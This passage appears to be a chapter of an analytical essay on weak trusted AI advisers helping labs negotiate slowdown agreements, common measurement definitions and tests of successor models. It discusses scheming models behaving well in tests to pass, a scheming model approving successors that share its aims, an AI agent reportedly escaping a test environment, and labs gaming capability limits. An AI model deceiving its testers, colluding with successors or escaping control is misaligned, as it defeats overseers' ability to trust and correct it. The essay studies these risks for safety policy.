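A weak adviser becomes less useful as its knowledge goes out of date and rivals get better models. Its users therefore need a bootstrap, which means using a model they can trust now to obtain agreements, institutions or better-tested advisers that will remain when that trust has gone. The adviser could help Lab A and Lab B reach an agreement that gives them more time, set up measurements and inspections that people can run without it, or test a more capable adviser, which would then help test the next one.

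### Agreements that buy time

By late 2026 the leading labs had proposals of their own to negotiate over. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November he set out principles for legislation (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He still opposes a pause because he thinks it infeasible, fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and believes that companies can build it safely. But he wants a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors.

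After training a much more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links to pressure from investors. During those 14 days, Anthropic may still use the new model for safety and security work (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

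Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of how AI might speed up AI research to estimate the delay from such waits. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. These estimates are rough because they come from a single forecasting model. The delays are short because researchers carry on during each wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that a longer delay, of an extra year or two, could greatly reduce the risk. The external review of DeepMind's inability argument took three months, which would fit within the 126-day delay but not the 37-day one.

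OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Labs would agree on the limits and go past each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where that limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

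### Choosing a yardstick

A limit on capability needs a measure of capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.) A language model gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

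perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gave each correct piece of text a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's loss, which researchers measure after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

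Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, so a limit on loss would encourage labs to get more out of that stage. Labs could also use the extra time to find better ways to train models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, so a lab could have gone from GPT-4o to o3 without breaking a limit on loss.

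Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how a lab might game a limit on perplexity. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick, but probably not every subtler one. Any better training methods that labs discovered under the limit would also build up unused, so capability could jump if somebody lifted or broke it. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would help, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance.

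Whoever sets the limit may have to do it quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The models would reach a limit set 0.05 below the current loss in less than four months at the new rate, compared with more than two years at the old one.

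### What a weak adviser could contribute to such a deal

A weak adviser could use what the two companies have published to make a table of their positions, and each company could correct its own column. A short version might look like this.

| | Amodei's waiting period | Altman and Brockman's limits |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A lab trains a much more capable model | A model reaches an agreed level of capability |
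| What the lab may not do | Use the model to help build the next one | Go further without showing adequate safeguards |
| How long it lasts | Perhaps 60 to 90 days; Anthropic has adopted 14 | Until the safeguards are adequate |
| Who checks | Amodei's wider plan puts outside evaluators inside labs | Not stated |

The adviser would have to leave the last cell as it is rather than invent an answer, because the gap shows the negotiators what they still have to discuss.

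A weak adviser could also draft terms. A waiting period needs a date on which training counts as finished, a test for "much more capable", and a definition of research that improves capabilities. A model can write ten versions of each in a few minutes for lawyers to choose from.

Looking for loopholes also suits a weak model, because people can confirm each one by reading the clause. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might count as safety research, for example, even though it also makes the model more capable. A lab might also split one large improvement across several models, so that no single step was big enough to start the wait. But the model can miss some loopholes, so the labs could not treat a clean report as proof that a draft was sound. If a draft has five loopholes and the model finds each one independently 60 percent of the time, it will find all five in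 about 8 percent of cases (0.6⁵).

A weak adviser could not tell the labs whether 60 days is long enough, because that depends on forecasts that experts dispute. It probably could not detect a lab gaming perplexity, and it could not penalise anyone. Larsen and colleagues think detection would take skilled auditors, who would read the training code and data and try to draw out abilities that the lab had hidden.

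A short wait could make a longer one easier to agree on. Suppose Lab A puts the chance that Lab B will slow down at 60 percent, just below the 2/3 it needs in the assurance game to justify slowing down too. Lab A also thinks a lab willing to slow down would keep to a short wait 95 percent of the time, and a lab determined to race would do so 50 percent of the time. If outside evaluators confirm that Lab B kept to the wait, Lab A's estimate rises to 0.57/(0.57 + 0.20), or 74 percent, and slowing down becomes its better choice.

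If the wait sets a racing lab back so little that the lab would keep to it 90 percent of the time, the estimate rises only to 61 percent. Anthropic's 14-day wait may be too short to persuade a rival of much. Its decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks is better evidence, since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Institutions that work without the adviser

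People can tell whether they have built something lasting by asking whether it would still work if they switched the adviser off. They could still use a definition that both labs' lawyers understand, but not a monitoring system whose records only the adviser ever read.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides up its computing power. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The proposal doesn't rely on a weak model, but one could help rival labs agree on common definitions for the measurements. Suppose two labs each report spending 20 percent of their computing power on safety, but Lab A includes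 routine tests of new products and Lab B doesn't. An adviser could point out the difference. Once the labs had agreed on a definition, an accountant could apply it for years.

Clear definitions can also make an agreement hold even if inspectors catch no more cheats. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by being honest if (q − f)F is greater than 1, where q is the share of cheats caught, f is the share of honest labs wrongly accused, and F is the penalty. If q is 50 percent, f is 20 percent and F is 3, the result is 0.9, so a lab does better by cheating. If clearer terms cut f to 5 percent, the result rises to 1.35, and the lab does better by being honest.

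Forethought suggests that AI systems with strong records, if enough people trusted them, could help rivals form similar expectations about the future. But a weak adviser's record applies only to that model, and loses its value when the labs stop using it. Evaluators and arbitrators can build records that last longer. In a trial, an adviser could write its own ruling on each dispute while a human arbitrator made the binding one. After fifty disputes, the labs would have fifty human precedents and a list of the cases where the two rulings differed. Some of those differences would reveal ambiguous clauses, which the labs could rewrite.

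The adviser's mistakes can also last. If it proposed a poor definition and nobody noticed, inspectors might still be applying that definition long after the labs stopped using the model. The labs could limit the damage by recording which clauses the model drafted and setting a date for people to review them.

### Advisers that test their successors

Using each trusted adviser to help test the next one looks like a natural way to keep up with progress. The old model can write thousands of test questions, run them on the new model and report the results. Because the old model is too weak to scheme, people have good reason to think it isn't covertly protecting its successor.

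But an inability argument covers only the model it describes. If the successor is also below the scheming threshold, testers can make a new argument for it, and the old model can help gather the evidence. Once a successor is above the threshold, nobody can argue that it is too weak to do serious harm covertly, however honestly its predecessor tested it. People then need evidence about its goals, or oversight strong enough to prevent such harm whatever its goals are.

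The evidence about a successor's goals would have to be very strong. In the example that introduced trust from inability, a weak model with bad goals had at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing serious covert harm. Suppose a successor with bad goals would have a 1 in 2 chance of doing such harm. To keep the overall risk at 1 in 1,000, testers would have to show that the chance of bad goals was at most 1 in 500. The estimates mentioned earlier for scheming in much more capable systems were 15 and 25 percent.

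A weak tester can't supply that evidence by itself, since a capable schemer would behave well in its tests. Errors also build up along the chain. If each round of testing has a 5 percent chance of letting a scheming model through, the chance that at least one gets through in ten rounds is about 40 percent. A scheming model that got through could then approve successors that shared its aims. To guard against this, people would have to test every new model themselves instead of relying on the previous model's verdict.

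Anthropic already uses its newest models for some of this work. According to Parekh, they did much of the searching that found more than 18,000 security problems in the company's own systems. Using models this way requires little trust because an engineer can confirm a flaw that a model points out, but nobody can confirm in the same way that a successor model has good goals.

### How capable should the last adviser be?

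At some point people may want more help than any trusted model can give. Some AI safety researchers consider an extreme case in which a careful developer is 1 to 12 months ahead of a reckless rival. The developer has to do a lot of strategic and scientific work that is hard to check, including negotiating with the rival, and it has too few people to finish in time. So it considers handing most of the decisions this work involves to AI systems.

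The developer has to divide its lead between training better models, testing them for scheming, and using them. More training improves a model's judgement, but it also makes the model better at fooling tests, probably makes it more likely to scheme, and leaves less time for testing and using it. More testing can lower the chance that the model schemes, but not its ability to do so. The table gives invented numbers for a developer with a 12-month lead, on the assumption that a scheming adviser always ruins the work.

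| Months spent on training | Chance that the adviser schemes | Chance that an honest adviser finishes in time | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 30% | 29% |
| 5 | 10% | 70% | 63% |
| 9 | 25% | 60% | 45% |

In this example the developer does best by stopping after five months, although it could have built a more capable adviser. Supporters of an early handoff would also stop once the AI systems had the judgement of good human experts and then let them work largely unsupervised.

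They would give up supervision because it is slow. On one rough estimate, the work would take people 25 to 125 years and the rival is three months away, so the AI systems would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as people. If people checked the work closely, it might go ten times as fast, but not a hundred times.

An adviser like this is weak only compared with what the developer could have built. A system with an expert's judgement and nobody watching it could do enormous covert harm, so trust in it would rest on tests of its goals rather than on an inability to do harm. Handing over control early also has a drawback that the table omits. If the adviser does scheme, the disaster comes sooner, and governments and the labs lose time in which they might have solved the problem.

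Agreements that give the developer more time would make this choice less severe. If a 60-day wait delayed the rival by the 126 days that Gould and Bostock estimate, the rival would be about seven months away, and the AI systems would have to work only 42 to 210 times as fast as people, which is still too fast for close supervision. Even on the lowest estimate of the work, a tenfold speed-up would be enough only if the developer had two and a half years. So a weak adviser probably does more good by helping to negotiate a long slowdown than by testing a chain of successors, because the slowdown reduces the need to rely on a successor.

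### Is advice what the labs lack?

People wrote and published the 2026 proposals, so the labs don't seem short of ideas for slowing down, but critics think they lack the will. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the driver ought to stop but Amodei offers to go slightly slower. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI systems can improve themselves. A 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days.

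Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks regulation has to change the incentives, because the market rewards companies for racing. He also objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down.

These critics are largely right, and a weak adviser can't make investors patient. But how far a lab is willing to go depends partly on its rivals. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. It says the pause really hurt its competitive position, and it argues for shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind, as Constantin reports. A lab that would wait only 14 days on its own might accept 60 if others did the same. An adviser could help such labs turn vague offers into terms that somebody can check. It could also help legislators,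 who would have to write Karpf's regulations for companies that know far more about AI than they do.

The labs could get most of this help from a human mediator. With a few lawyers, the mediator could do everything in the table of positions and probably find more loopholes. Even in talks between dozens of governments, where a model's speed matters more, a human mediator could run the talks and use the model for clerical work. This would also protect the parties from many of the model's mistakes, because someone who understood the negotiation would read its work before they did.

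### Cartels and coup plotters

Competitors may agree to hold back a product for safety or to raise prices, and the two agreements may look much the same to a model. A weak model is more likely to confuse them because it is less likely to notice what its users are really planning.

A coup illustrates Forethought's warning about small cliques. Plotters normally need many helpers, and any of them might talk. If 50 people each have a 5 percent chance of revealing the plan, it stays secret only about 8 percent of the time. If AI tools let 10 people do the same work, that rises to about 60 percent. A model that finds loopholes could also show plotters the weak points in a constitution.

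Supporters of coordination tools reply that somebody will build them anyway, and that careful developers can at least build safer versions. That is a reason to influence the designs, but it doesn't show that anyone should speed up their development. A better reply is that people can choose tools that are of little use for secret agreements. Labs that agree to slow down for safety have good reason to publish their terms, which a cartel would have good reason to hide. If loophole-finding tools are widely available, the people who defend an institution can also use them to repair its rules before anyone exploits the loopholes.

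The sealed mediator is harder to defend, because the secrecy that protects Lab A's true position would also protect price-fixing. The labs could let a competition regulator see any deal the mediator produced, while keeping failed offers secret. People who ran their own copy of the mediator to collude would ignore this rule, so it would protect the public only from people who use the official service.

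### The habit of relying on advice

Success with weak advisers may also lead people to rely on later ones that are not trustworthy. Suppose Lab A's managers use a weak adviser successfully for two years, and the developer then replaces it with a much more capable model under the same name and interface. The managers will probably trust the new model as much as the old one, even though their experience with the old one doesn't show that the new one is trustworthy.

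They may not learn much from good experience with the new model either. If they think there is a 15 percent chance that it schemes, and it then gives them 100 good answers on routine matters, the chance may still be 15 percent, because a scheming model would have reason to answer routine questions well and wait for an important one.

The labs' agreement could name the exact model, tools and tasks they had approved, and end that approval automatically if any of these changed. The labs could also plant known errors in the adviser's drafts to measure whether staff were becoming careless. If staff caught nine out of ten errors in the first year but only five out of ten in the third, the labs would know that staff were checking the drafts less carefully.

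These rules would be hardest to keep when they mattered most. If Lab B switched to a much better adviser during a negotiation, Lab A's managers would be under great pressure to upgrade immediately and test later. An agreement requiring both labs to announce a change of adviser and wait for new tests would relieve some of that pressure, though each lab would still have to trust the other not to consult a stronger model in private.
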